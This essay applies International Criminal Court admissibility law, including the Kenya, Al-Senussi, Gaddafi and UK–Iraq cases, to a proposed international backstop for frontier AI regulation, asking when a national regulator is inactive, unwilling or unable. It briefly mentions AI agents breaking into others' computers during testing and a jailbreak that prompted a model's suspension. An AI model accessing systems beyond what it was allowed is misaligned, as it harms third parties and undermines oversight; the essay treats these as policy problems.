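Two years later, Kenya tested how much a state has to do. The Court had summoned six prominent Kenyans, in two cases, over post-election violence. Kenya replied that it could deal with the matter itself and would soon be able to hold the trials, since it had adopted a new constitution in 2010 and was setting up new judicial structures, according to *Appeals Court Rejects Kenya Bid to Take Back Cases* (2011). It also argued that it did not have to investigate the same six people, only people at the same level of the hierarchy.

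The appeals judges disagreed, with one dissent, in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Republic of Kenya against the decision* (2011), which concerned William Ruto and two others. They held that once the Court has summoned particular suspects, a national investigation must cover the same individuals and "substantially the same conduct". The ICC's *Situation in Kenya* records that the judges applied the same test to the other three suspects. Investigating means taking steps to find out whether the suspects are responsible, such as interviewing witnesses, collecting documents or carrying out forensic analyses, and it is not enough for a state to be prepared to take them.

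Kenya had submitted 29 documents, most of them about judicial reforms or future plans. Only two related specifically to the case. One was a letter in which the attorney general told the police to investigate the six suspects. He wrote it two weeks after Kenya had challenged the Court's right to hear the cases. The other was a report in which the police said that investigators were "on the ground" but gave no details of what they had done. Kenya also claimed that officers had gone back to the crime scenes, but produced no records of when or where.

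Kenya argued that the Court should presume a government's statements to be accurate unless there was compelling evidence against them. The judges found this "untenable" and required the state to prove that it was investigating. A state has a similar burden at the earlier stage, when it asks the Prosecutor to defer. In a dispute with Venezuela, the ICC (2024) confirmed that the state must supply the relevant information. *ICC rejects Venezuela appeal against protest probe* reports that the judges who first heard the dispute had found only "limited investigative steps".

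At this stage the judges ask only whether investigative steps exist, and consider later whether they are genuine. An AI treaty should also keep these questions separate. A regulator would have acted if it had demanded the test results for the hospital model, questioned the engineers, run its own evaluation or ordered the developer to wait. It would not be enough for its government to have founded an AI safety institute, published a strategy or promised a bill. These may be excellent policies, but like Kenya's new constitution, they are not investigative steps.

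The regulator should have to show dated records, such as a letter to the developer or a log of its tests. Governments will object that these contain trade secrets or security information. The Rome Statute partly addresses this problem by letting a state insist on confidentiality when the Prosecutor defers to it and asks about its proceedings. A similar rule would protect a developer's secrets from the public, but not from an international body whose staff come from rival countries.

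Kenya also complained that a state may lack the evidence that the Prosecutor has. Its police said that some of the names on the Court's list had surprised them. The judges rejected this argument because a state that isn't investigating someone has no competing claim to the case, whatever the reason. That rule would be too harsh for AI, because a hospital abroad or an independent researcher might discover a danger before the developer's own regulator hears of it. The regulator shouldn't be declared inactive on the same day. The international body should send its evidence with the notice and count only the time after that when deciding whether the regulator has failed to act.

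### What is the case?

In the ICC's later proceedings, a case consists of a person and what that person allegedly did. AI has no obvious equivalent. The drafters could define the case as a company, a model, a training run or a type of risk, and each choice would change what a state has to do to keep the international body out:

| If the case is | The state could point to | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
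| The company | Any inquiry into the developer | A privacy inquiry protects all its models from review |
| The model | Any review of that model | A review for illegal content counts as a review of hacking ability |
| The training run | An inspection of that run | Nobody looks at dangers that arise later, such as a weak filter at release |
| The type of risk | A national programme on AI and hacking | Nobody has to examine the model itself |

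A broad definition of the case makes evasion easy. China's security assessments, for example, focus largely on content. If the case were defined only by the model, an assessment of a chatbot's political answers could prevent the international body from examining whether the same chatbot can attack hospitals. This could happen even if the Chinese regulator acted in good faith, because it would have carried out a real review of the right model. Kenya's proposal to the Court, that investigating someone at the same level should be enough, had a similar weakness. Under such a rule for AI, a host state could review a developer's safer model while the dangerous one went on sale.

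A narrow definition has the opposite problem, because a state can convict someone of a serious crime and still not count as having acted on the conduct at issue. In March 2015, an Ivorian court sentenced Simone Gbagbo, the former first lady of Côte d'Ivoire, to 20 years in prison for undermining state security. Two months later, the ICC's appeals judges confirmed that she could still face charges in The Hague, which included murder and rape as crimes against humanity (Coalition for the ICC, 2015). The lower chamber had found that the Ivorian authorities were not taking "tangible, concrete and progressive steps" on the conduct alleged before the Court (ICC, 2015).

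This may be acceptable for mass murder, because a conviction for a different crime does not answer for it. With AI, it could make the international body very intrusive. Suppose a regulator spends a year forcing a developer to protect its model's weights against theft. The international body then says it is worried about the model's ability to hack, and finds that the regulator has done nothing about that ability. Regulators have limited staff and must choose which dangers to deal with first, so if the body may define the case after seeing what a regulator has done, it will always be able to find a gap.

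The best definition probably combines a system, a danger and an activity. For the hospital model, these would be the model, its ability to break into hospital computers, and its planned release. For the Medicare break-in, they would be OpenAI's agent, its access to other people's computers, and the practice of testing it without the usual safeguards. A regulator that looked into all three would have acted, even if its tests or conclusion differed from the international body's. The training run would matter only when training is the activity that creates the danger.

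The word "substantially" is also worth borrowing, because developers often change their models. A review of one version should cover the next unless the change affects the danger in question, so that a state doesn't have to start again after every minor update. A developer also should not be able to turn an old case into a new one by renaming the model.

The definition can also become narrower as evidence builds up. In the Kenyan case, the appeals judges accepted that the outlines of a case are often vague when an investigation begins, and become precise only when the Court summons someone. An AI body could start with a general notice, for example that a developer's agents appear to be breaking into foreign computers during tests. A broad national inquiry into the developer's testing would be enough to answer it. If the body later had evidence about one agent, the state would have to show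 that it was examining that agent.

To prevent abuse, the body should have to describe the case in writing before the state replies. It could narrow the description later, but the state should then get another chance to act. This would cause some delay, but it would probably protect conscientious regulators better than any improvement in the definition.

### Is there already a duty to regulate?

A state can reasonably be criticised for inaction only if there was something it should have done. The Rome Statute lists the crimes within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction, and its preamble recalls that states have a duty to exercise criminal jurisdiction over those responsible for international crimes. No treaty contains a comparable list for frontier AI.

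Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together already oblige states to regulate AI under international law. They are concerned with the risk of human extinction, which they say is uncertain but generally agreed not to be zero. Under the precautionary principle, which is familiar from environmental law, states should not wait for scientific certainty before taking preventive measures if delay could lead to irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law, so it would bind states even without an AI treaty. They also argue that the right to life requires states to protect people actively as well as to refrain from killing them.

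If Druzin and colleagues are right, a host state with no rules on extinction risk is already breaking international law, and a backstop treaty would only add a way to respond to the breach. The main objection is that the precautionary principle may not be binding international law. They acknowledge that its exact legal contours "remain debated". A government that regards precaution as a guideline for environmental policy will not accept that it creates a duty to regulate software companies.

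Even a government that accepted the principle would not know how much regulation is enough, and it could pass a minimal law and say that it had taken preventive measures. The argument also covers only part of what a backstop is for. The hospital model could kill patients but is unlikely to wipe out humanity, so the case for acting on it would have to rest mostly on the right to life. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction, and many of the threatened patients are abroad. The argument may help campaigners and perhaps some judges, but it is too uncertain a basis for deciding when an international body may intervene.

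A backstop can work without such a duty. Congo may well have met its obligations by handing Katanga over, and the Court could still take the case. The Court's power depends on nobody investigating, and it does not have to find that the state has broken the law.

An AI treaty could follow this model by listing events that call for a national response, such as a test that reveals a specified dangerous capability, a model that gets into computers abroad, or a formal request from an affected state. If one of these happened and the host state did nothing, the international body could act. The treaty would still need minimum standards, but a government might find it easier to accept a list of events than a finding that it had violated the right to life.

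A clear list could also help officials who want to act. *Trends of National Implementation of the Rome Statute* (Oikya, 2022) quotes Anne-Marie Slaughter's description of the ICC as "a backstop and trigger" for domestic justice. Slaughter argued that the choice between a trial at home and one in The Hague helps people who want the trial at home. Similarly, an AI regulator could tell a reluctant minister that if the country did not examine the model, foreigners would. How well this works depends on whether the minister believes it, which is far from certain in the largest host states.

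### An accord, a state law and a decision not to regulate

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Would the accord let the United States claim that it had acted on the hospital model?

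Signing the accord would not by itself count as state action, because a general promise is not an examination of this model, just as Kenya's plans were not an investigation of Ruto. An audit would not be enough either if only the company received the results. Even if the auditor did thorough work and discovered the danger, the state would still have done nothing. The state would have acted if the official in charge of the accord obtained the audit, questioned the developer about the hospital attacks and asked it to delay the release. Those are concrete steps by a public authority on the case in question, even though the official lacks legal power.

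Some will find this too generous, since a government could avoid a finding of inaction with a few phone calls. But the international body would still have to decide whether the effort was genuine and whether the official could have done anything if the company had refused. It would do better to examine these questions openly than to pretend that nobody had looked. If the drafters want to rule out voluntary oversight from the start, they can make the power to stop a release one of the treaty's minimum standards.

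International law generally treats the acts of a province or a US state as acts of the country. If California's attorney general investigated whether the developer had followed its safety framework in testing the hospital model, the United States would have acted, even if the federal government had done nothing. California's law would not count as action by itself, and neither would an unread incident report. The inquiry would also have to concern the danger to hospitals, not just whether the company had published its framework on time.

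However, the international body might never hear about such an inquiry. Treaty notices go to the national government, which might dislike California's law and prefer not to rely on it. Washington could also cite a Californian inquiry that had barely begun. The treaty should let the regulator doing the work send its records directly to the international body. If Congress overrode California's law and ended the inquiry, the United States could no longer rely on it. The judges in the Katanga case looked at the facts at the time of the challenge, when Congo's own proceedings had already ended.

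The hardest case is a government that has considered regulation and decided against it. A parliament might hear experts for a year, conclude that existing laws are sufficient, and reject an AI bill. Article 17 protects a state's decision not to prosecute only if the state has investigated the case. By the same reasoning, the parliament's decision would not prevent the international body from acting on the hospital model, because the parliament never examined that model. But if a regulator tested the model, found that the hospitals had repaired their software, and allowed the release, the body would have to respect that decision unless the review was a sham.

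The parliament might reasonably feel insulted. It has considered the evidence more carefully than many countries that passed a law, and legislatures are supposed to make general decisions rather than inspect individual models. But a country that joined the treaty would have agreed in advance to examine the facts when one of the listed events occurred. Its decision not to regulate would still stand for everything else. A country that wants to keep the right to refuse such an examination should stay out of the treaty, and some important host states might do so.

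Decisions about AI also go out of date faster than decisions about crimes. A prosecutor who drops a case has judged a past event, and even then the ICC's Prosecutor can reconsider if new facts emerge. Even if a parliament was right to decide in 2024 that AI models were poor hackers, that decision doesn't justify ignoring a model from late 2026. The regulator's approval of the hospital model should likewise lapse if a later version can get past the repaired software.

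## Is the state unwilling? Sham oversight and the shielding of developers

A state is unwilling when it takes action that is not a genuine attempt to achieve its stated purpose. For example, a regulator might question the developer of the hospital model and run a few tests, but choose tests that the model was sure to pass. Unwillingness is much harder to establish than inaction because the international body has to judge whether a government is sincere.

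### Three grounds and the word "genuinely"

The second paragraph of *Rome Statute Art. 17* gives ICC judges three grounds for finding a state unwilling:

- The state is conducting the proceedings, or decided not to prosecute, in order to shield the person from criminal responsibility.
- There has been an unjustified delay that does not fit with an intent to bring the person to justice.
- The proceedings are not independent or impartial, and the state is conducting them in a way that does not fit with such an intent.

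Any one of the three grounds is enough to find a state unwilling. Only the shielding ground mentions purpose directly, but intent matters for the other two as well. A country with slow courts is not unwilling if it is honestly trying to hold the trial, nor is a country whose judge is biased but eager to convict.

Article 17 also covers states that are unwilling "genuinely" to investigate or prosecute. The word "genuinely" allows judges to look beyond the form of the proceedings, but not to assess their quality. The drafters considered stricter wording. According to the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2014), an early draft would have allowed a second trial if a national court had not "diligently prosecuted" the case. Even then, the drafters meant a lack of diligence so serious that it amounted to shielding, not ordinary mistakes. In 1996, several delegations also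 objected to a test of whether a national system was "ineffective", because they considered it too subjective and feared that the Court would end up judging a country's whole penal system.

Proving that a state meant to shield a suspect is difficult because ministers rarely put that intention in writing. Many officials contribute to a decision, often with different motives, and each step may have an innocent explanation even if the steps together look suspicious.

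Shielding is also hard to identify in AI regulation because governments openly want their AI companies to succeed. A minister might approve the hospital model quickly because she has studied the danger and thinks the benefits outweigh it, which is a legitimate decision even if other countries disagree. Or she might approve it quickly because she would rather not know about the danger, which is shielding. She would probably cite innovation and jobs in both cases. A criminal court can identify shielding more easily, since a state has no comparable legitimate interest in a murder suspect going free.

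### A suspect his government wanted to punish

Abdullah Al-Senussi ran intelligence for the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi. In June 2011 the ICC issued a warrant for his arrest on charges of murder and persecution during the suppression of protests in Benghazi. After Gaddafi's fall, Libya wanted to try Al-Senussi itself, and in April 2013 it challenged the Court's right to hear the case.

The pre-trial judges ruled for Libya that October. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Decision on the admissibility of the case*, Libya had collected witness statements, written orders, medical records and flight documents. The judges saw no sign that Libya was trying to protect Al-Senussi, and no unjustified delay. He had no lawyer, but they attributed this to the country's poor security rather than to any wish to let him escape justice.

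They also explained that Libya had the burden of proof but had to defend its sincerity only once somebody raised specific and substantiated doubts. An AI treaty could use the same rule, which would require a regulator to answer precise accusations while preventing a rival government from tying it up with vague ones.

Al-Senussi's lawyers appealed, arguing that violations of his rights made Libya unwilling. The appeals judges unanimously rejected this argument in July 2014. They held that unwillingness mainly concerns proceedings that help a suspect evade justice, "in the equivalent of sham proceedings". If every unfair trial counted, the ICC would come close to being a human rights court that supervises national justice systems. The judges made an exception for proceedings so unfair that they offer no genuine justice, such as a trial that is only a prelude to an execution. A court in Tripoli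 sentenced Al-Senussi to death in July 2015, after a trial that drew much criticism, though not for leniency.

For AI, the judgment suggests that a regulator's excessive strictness toward a developer should not count as unwillingness. The developer can complain to its national courts, and a backstop exists to prevent harm abroad, which excessive strictness rarely causes.

The appeals judges also confirmed that bias alone is not enough, and that the conduct of the case must also be inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. This rule makes sense for AI regulators too, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have worked for the companies that build them. A former employee of the developer might be the best person to examine the hospital model. The international body should object only if her examination was weak, for instance if she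 left out tests that the model had failed before.

### British forces in Iraq

Libya's new rulers had strong reasons to punish Al-Senussi. An AI body would more often deal with a government that has reasons to protect the developer. The ICC's examination of British forces in Iraq is a better guide to that situation, because Britain has a working legal system and its government had a clear interest in the outcome.

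In 2006 the ICC closed a preliminary examination of British soldiers' conduct in Iraq. It reopened the examination in 2014 and closed it again on 9 December 2020. In a preliminary examination, the Prosecutor decides whether to seek a full investigation. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Extracts from the OTP's Final Report on the Situation in Iraq/UK* (2021) found a reasonable basis to believe that British soldiers killed at least seven people in their custody in 2003, subjected at least 54 detainees to torture, cruel treatment or humiliation between 2003 and 2009, and committed rape or other sexual violence against seven detainees.

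The army's first inquiries were inadequate, and the Office noted that this was hardly in dispute. In 2010, after losing in court, the government set up the Iraq Historic Allegations Team (IHAT) to conduct criminal investigations. The defence secretary shut it down in 2017, and a smaller service police unit took over the remaining cases. In more than ten years, the two bodies examined thousands of allegations and referred a handful of cases to the military prosecutor, who declined to prosecute any of them. By June 2020 the investigators had dismissed all but one of the complaints, according to The National. The only war crimes conviction under the British law that implements the Rome Statute came from an earlier court martial, which sentenced Corporal Donald Payne in 2007 to a year in prison for inhuman treatment (Human Rights Watch, 2020).

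There were also more direct signs of shielding. Ministers had called the allegations spurious and the lawyers bringing them parasites. In 2019 the BBC and the Sunday Times published claims by former IHAT investigators of a cover-up, and the Prosecutor's staff then interviewed several former employees. Opinio Juris' *The Nine Words that (Wrongly) Doomed the Iraq Investigation* (2020) quotes extensively from their accounts of blocked requests to interview witnesses, mislabelled boxes of documents, and military staff who restricted access to files. IHAT worked from an army base and relied on the defence ministry's computer systems.

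The Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, nevertheless concluded that she could not show shielding. Her staff had put the claims to the heads of the British bodies and found their explanations generally reasonable. Much of the evidence was weak, with little forensic material and inconsistent testimony given years after the events. IHAT's criteria for filtering out allegations seemed reasonable, and the High Court had approved them. Britain's civilian courts had also been diligent and independent throughout and often forced the government to act.

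A disciplinary tribunal found in 2017 that Phil Shiner, the lawyer whose firm had submitted most of the allegations, had acted dishonestly in connection with one group of claims. This gave investigators a legitimate reason to be more sceptical of his other clients, but also gave ministers an excuse to dismiss every claimant. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor accepted the scepticism but not the blanket dismissal. It noted that 71 of the 82 investigations still open in February 2020 rested on claims from Shiner's firm, so the investigators clearly did not regard them all as worthless.

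The decision's critics objected mainly to the standard of proof. Opinio Juris points out that the Prosecutor was only deciding whether to ask judges for permission to investigate, which requires a "reasonable basis", but her staff looked for evidence of shielding that they could rely on in court. They cited a "high threshold" from the Al-Senussi appeal, which concerned a specific case at a later stage. Human Rights Watch adds that such a standard is almost impossible to meet before the Prosecutor has full powers to investigate. It also faults her for treating decisions one by one and giving too little weight to the political context, above all the early closure of IHAT. In a separate statement, Human Rights Watch (2020) expressed concern that powerful countries get easier treatment than those with "less clout".

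The critics are probably right that the standard was too high. Bensouda needed proof before she could get the powers to look for it. An AI treaty should therefore require little evidence for demanding a regulator's records and more for taking a decision away from it. A lower standard may not have led to convictions in the Iraq cases, though, because good evidence really was lacking.

However, the evidence was poor partly because the army had not collected it properly in 2003. That failure, deliberate or not, later served as an innocent explanation for closing cases. The same could easily happen with AI if a regulator never requires a developer to keep records of what its agents do. A year later, the regulator could truthfully report that it found no evidence of a break-in. The international body should ask whether the state caused the gap in the evidence and, if so, count that against the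 state.

### Seven ways to shield a developer

Shielding means using law, secrecy or weak proceedings to protect a developer from real oversight. Most of the methods below also have legitimate uses, so the international body would need to know what evidence distinguishes shielding from legitimate use.

A legislature can pass an immunity or safe-harbour law that protects a developer from lawsuits or penalties, either outright or on condition that it follows certain standards. In 2020 the British government proposed a presumption against prosecuting soldiers for most crimes committed overseas more than five years earlier. Amnesty International (2020) objected that war crimes investigations can be obstructed and delayed until such a time limit has passed. The ICC Prosecutor warned that the court could take the Iraq cases if a time limit blocked them. When Parliament passed the law in 2021, it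 excluded genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture from the presumption.

A milder example in AI is a Texas law, in force since January 2026, that gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with a recognised risk management framework. The innocent explanation for such a law is that it rewards companies for taking precautions. That explanation is believable if somebody checks the precautions and the regulator can still stop a dangerous model. It is much less believable if the protection is unconditional, or if the legislature passes the law after an incident and makes it retroactive.

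**Pre-emption of stricter local rules.** A national government can override a province or state that regulates more strictly. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California's AI law was still in force in late 2026. A government can reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules are a burden and that a model's dangers do not stop at state borders. The best evidence of whether it is shielding developers is what replaces the local rules, and when. A national law that covers the same dangers from the same day would support the government's argument. If the law abolishes California's incident reporting requirement and promises a federal system later, developers get a period without oversight,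 and the government should have to explain why it could not wait.

**Secrecy and national security exemptions.** A regulator might report that it has tested the hospital model and is satisfied, but classify everything else. The national security exemption in the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves room for this. A full account of how the model breaks into hospitals would help anyone who wanted to do it. That is a good reason to classify the method of attack, but hardly the date of the test, the testers' qualifications or their conclusion. The international body could also offer to send a few inspectors with security clearance, although British investigators who had the necessary vetting still could not get all the files. A state that refuses even cleared inspectors, or that classified the results only after another country complained, probably has something to hide.

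Governments may rely on outside evaluators whom the developer chooses or pays, and who depend on it for their next contract. The external auditors in the voluntary White House accord could be in this position. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports another proposal, in which Anthropic would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. All three companies have the necessary expertise, but they have also invested in Anthropic.

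A developer paying its evaluator is not suspicious in itself, because companies pay their financial auditors too. Stronger signs of sham oversight are that the developer can dismiss an evaluator who reports bad results, or that the evaluator needs the developer's approval to send results to the regulator. The international body could also ask how many evaluators the developer approached before finding one that would clear the model.

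A state can find that a developer broke the rules, impose a token fine and close the case. If the treaty bars second proceedings, the fine would also prevent the international body from bringing its own case. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be about a millionth of the company's value. That doesn't make California's law a sham, since bad publicity may worry a developer more than the fine.

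One proposal in the Rome Statute negotiations would have let the Court retry people whose national sentences were "manifestly inadequate", but the final text has no such exception. An AI treaty could avoid disputes over the right size of a fine by making the test whether the state required the developer to fix the problem. A small fine with an order to repair the hospital model's filter would be genuine oversight, whereas a large fine that left the filter unchanged would be closer to a fee for releasing the model.

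**Endless investigations.** While an investigation is open, a government can tell other countries that it is dealing with the matter. The British inquiries into Iraq lasted more than a decade, and the last investigative unit closed in 2021. Investigations often run long for honest reasons, such as technical evidence or witnesses abroad. Sometimes the regulator has too few staff, which is inability rather than unwillingness. The international body could check the file for long gaps without interviews or tests, which would need an explanation. But the clearest sign is whether the regulator protects people in the meantime. A regulator that needs a year to study the hospital model can order the developer to delay the release. If it lets the release go ahead while it investigates, the long investigation benefits only the developer.

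A government could reclassify a training run as military by moving it into a defence programme, where civilian regulators have no authority. The EU's AI Act already exempts purely military systems, though this is not evidence that any European government has abused the exemption. A model may really be intended for defence, but the same model can often do both civilian and military work. Earlier in 2026, according to Bove, the US defence department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

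The international body can learn little about a model from the label "military", so it should look at who uses the model and whether a civilian version is on sale. It should also check when the model was reclassified, since a change in the week after a failed safety test would be hard to explain. If the armed forces apply their own safety review to the model, the reclassification may have changed the regulator without weakening oversight, although a state that trains its own models would be reviewing its own work.

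### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The Fable 5 case shows how difficult it can be to classify a state's action. On 12 June 2026, in a letter to Anthropic, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards and was available to the general public. The ban applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

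The letter did not say exactly what the danger was. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, known software flaws, and it said that other public models could find them too. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reports that the government acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that officials had earlier tried and failed to stop the release. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government gave outsiders little information to check the company's account.

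In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June it relaxed the controls on both models. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release.

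Suppose Britain had asked an international body whether the United States was genuinely dealing with the danger that Fable 5 might help someone attack British hospitals. None of the three grounds in Article 17(2) would fit well. The US government was hardly shielding Anthropic, and nobody could accuse it of delay. The earlier dispute over military use might raise doubts about its impartiality. But if the order was partly retaliation, that would give Anthropic a reason to go to court without showing that the government was protecting the company.

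Most of the protection the order gave Britain was nevertheless unintended. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, Americans would have kept their access, and an American criminal could have used the jailbreak against a hospital in Leeds. British patients were fully protected from the models for two weeks mainly because Anthropic could not make that check.

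The end of the suspension is just as hard to assess. If the jailbreak was as trivial as Anthropic claimed, there was no danger and the suspension was a mistake. If it was serious, something must have made the model safe enough by 30 June. "Alignment" with American interests could mean that engineers had fixed the safeguards, which would help Britain, or that the company had agreed to cooperate with the government in future, which would not.

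The international body would need to know what the jailbreak allowed, what had changed by 30 June, and whether anyone had considered the danger to people abroad. The US government could answer in confidence, and if its answers were good, it would not matter that the public never saw them. If it refused to answer, the body should treat the danger to Britain as unexamined, without accusing the United States of shielding anyone. US officials would find this perverse after acting so quickly, but if secret criteria were enough to keep the body out, any government could avoid scrutiny by issuing a press release and ordering a short suspension.

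### Testing the purpose or the results

An AI treaty could follow the Rome Statute and ask what the state was trying to do, or it could ignore motives and ask what the state achieved. The two tests often disagree:

| Case | Test of purpose | Test of results |
|---|---|---|
| British inquiries into abuse in Iraq | Passes, because nobody could prove an intent to shield | Fails, because thousands of allegations led to no prosecutions |
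| Suspension of Fable 5 | Passes, because the order hurt the developer | Seems to pass, because the models went offline |
| A careful review clears the hospital model, which later causes harm | Passes | Fails |
| A sham review clears a model that happens to be harmless | Fails, if someone can prove the sham | Passes |

A test of purpose is too lenient towards governments that hide their motives well, and it may be too hard on honest ones that talk carelessly. If a minister boasts that she will never let regulators slow down the national champion, her statement is strong evidence of a bad purpose, even if the regulator ignores her and does its job. An international body with limited political support will also avoid accusing a government of bad faith, and this reluctance would probably most benefit the countries that most need watching.

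Results are easier to observe, but they depend partly on luck. The worst accidents should be rare, so a negligent regulator could have a perfect record for years. Its negligence would show up in the results only after serious harm, such as hospitals going offline. Counting fines or suspensions would reward regulators for showy action against minor problems. The international body would also have to decide what a good result is, which would revive the concern about an "ineffective" system that the Rome Statute's negotiators raised in 1996.

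A better test is whether the state's regulator acted as it would have if it honestly wanted to know whether the model was dangerous and to prevent the harm if it was. The tests it ran, the questions it asked and what it did with the answers are all on record. It would help to list warning signs, such as a missing test, a long gap in the file or an evaluator whom the developer could dismiss. An expert paper for the ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2003) provides a precedent, with its list of signs of unwillingness and inability.

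No single sign should be enough, because each can have an innocent explanation. But once another country had documented several of them, the host state would have to produce records that explain them, as under the burden-of-proof rule in the Al-Senussi case. If it could not, the international body would find that the review was not genuine, without having to decide whether the cause was corruption, patriotism or a minister's friendship with the chief executive.

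This test would still give some wrong results. A disorganised but honest regulator could fail because it had lost its files, and a clever government could pass by producing thorough records for a review whose outcome it had already decided. The international body could catch some of these sham reviews by repeating one or two of the regulator's tests itself. Even the British inquiries might have passed. Britain would have had to explain the blocked interviews and the early closure of IHAT, but the Prosecutor's staff found most of its explanations reasonable.

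## Is the state unable? Measuring a regulator's capacity

A regulator can act in good faith and still fail because it lacks the legal power, access, staff or technical equipment it needs. Governments may find a charge of inability less insulting than one of unwillingness, and outsiders can check much of a regulator's capacity by reading statutes and counting staff. But the ICC's rule on inability is a poor model for AI, because it was written for broken court systems.

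### Article 17(3) and the Gaddafi case

Article 17(3) of the Rome Statute sets a two-part test for inability. There must be a "total or substantial collapse or unavailability" of the national judicial system, and this must prevent the state from obtaining the accused or the necessary evidence, or from otherwise carrying out its proceedings.

The main rulings concern Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan dictator. A militia in the town of Zintan had held him since November 2011, and Libya's new government wanted to try him in Tripoli. On 31 May 2013 the ICC (2013) rejected Libya's claim to the case, partly because Libya was unable to conduct it. Libya had courts, a code of criminal procedure and 14 prosecutors on the investigation. The judges accepted that its institutions might "exist and function", but found them unavailable for this case.

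The judges gave three reasons. After 18 months, the government had still not persuaded the militia to hand Gaddafi over, and Libya had told the judges that its law did not allow a trial in his absence while the authorities knew where in the country he was. Prosecutors could not interview two witnesses because the witnesses were in prisons the government did not control. And no one had found Gaddafi a lawyer, although Libya was approaching the bar associations of Tunisia and Egypt.

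Libya lost its appeal in May 2014, but mostly for a different reason. According to the ICC (2014), the majority agreed with the lower chamber that Libya had not shown it was investigating the same case. Only Judge Sang-Hyun Song, in a separate opinion, relied on Libya's failure to get custody. The idea that a working system can be "unavailable" for one case therefore has less authority than it might seem.

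It is still the most useful part of the rule for AI. A country can have honest courts and a competent civil service but nobody who can tell whether a frontier model is dangerous. Its institutions have not collapsed, so under a strict reading of Article 17(3) it would count as able to regulate the hospital model. Under the Gaddafi reading, the international body could at least ask whether the country's system works for that model.

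A second problem is harder to fix by interpretation. The judges measured Libya against its own law, which set a fairly high standard because it guaranteed defendants various rights. An AI regulator whose law requires almost nothing of developers could easily carry out all its duties and pass the same test, so the treaty would need its own list of what a regulator must be able to do.

### Five capacities

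Such a list could have five items, each of which an outsider can check:

| Capacity | What an auditor could look for | What happens to the hospital model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to compel | A statute that lets the regulator demand information, and a penalty for refusing | The developer declines to answer |
| Access to models and records | Recent cases in which the regulator got a model before release, with its safeguards switched off, and the developer's test logs | Testers see only the filtered version |
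| Expert staff | People who can design and interpret hacking tests, and how many posts are vacant | Nobody notices that the tests were too easy |
| Computing resources | Secure machines and a budget for repeated tests | The regulator runs a few short tests, or borrows the developer's servers |
| Power to enforce a stop | A power to block a release, and an official who can use it at short notice | The regulator knows about the danger and watches the release |

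A regulator needs access to the model without safeguards because users may find ways around them, as someone apparently did with Fable 5. It needs computing resources because an agent may work on one task for hours and succeed only on some attempts, so a single run is weak evidence. It needs all five capacities for the same model, since even excellent testers are of little use if the developer can keep the model from them.

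### What the American and British institutes can do

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its actual funding at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan spread over two years.

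Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House removed the centre's director in April and that the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The centre still had no permanent head in November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House.

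Accounts differ on how far the centre's work stalled. Dean Ball mentioned a stop-work order, but Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments, while internal evaluations continued. Transformer's two sources also said that testing went on. Even the halt in publication may have had exceptions, since NIST, the centre's parent institute, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The centre probably kept most of its ability to test models but lost much of its ability to share the results, which for an affected state is nearly as bad as a halt in testing.

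The centre's larger weakness is legal. Transformer points out that nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government has to listen to it. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June directive took the model offline, but the evaluation apparently had little influence on the decision.

Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. AP reports a budget eight times as large but appears to leave out the loan, so both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The extra funding seems to produce results. OpenAI's safety reports for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found.

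Yet the institute still lacks statutory powers. If the hospital model came from a London company, the institute would probably discover the danger but could do little except warn people. The US government could stop the model, as it showed in June, but it might not consult its own testers first. Neither country is anywhere near a collapse, but both have gaps that the people running a backstop would need to know about.

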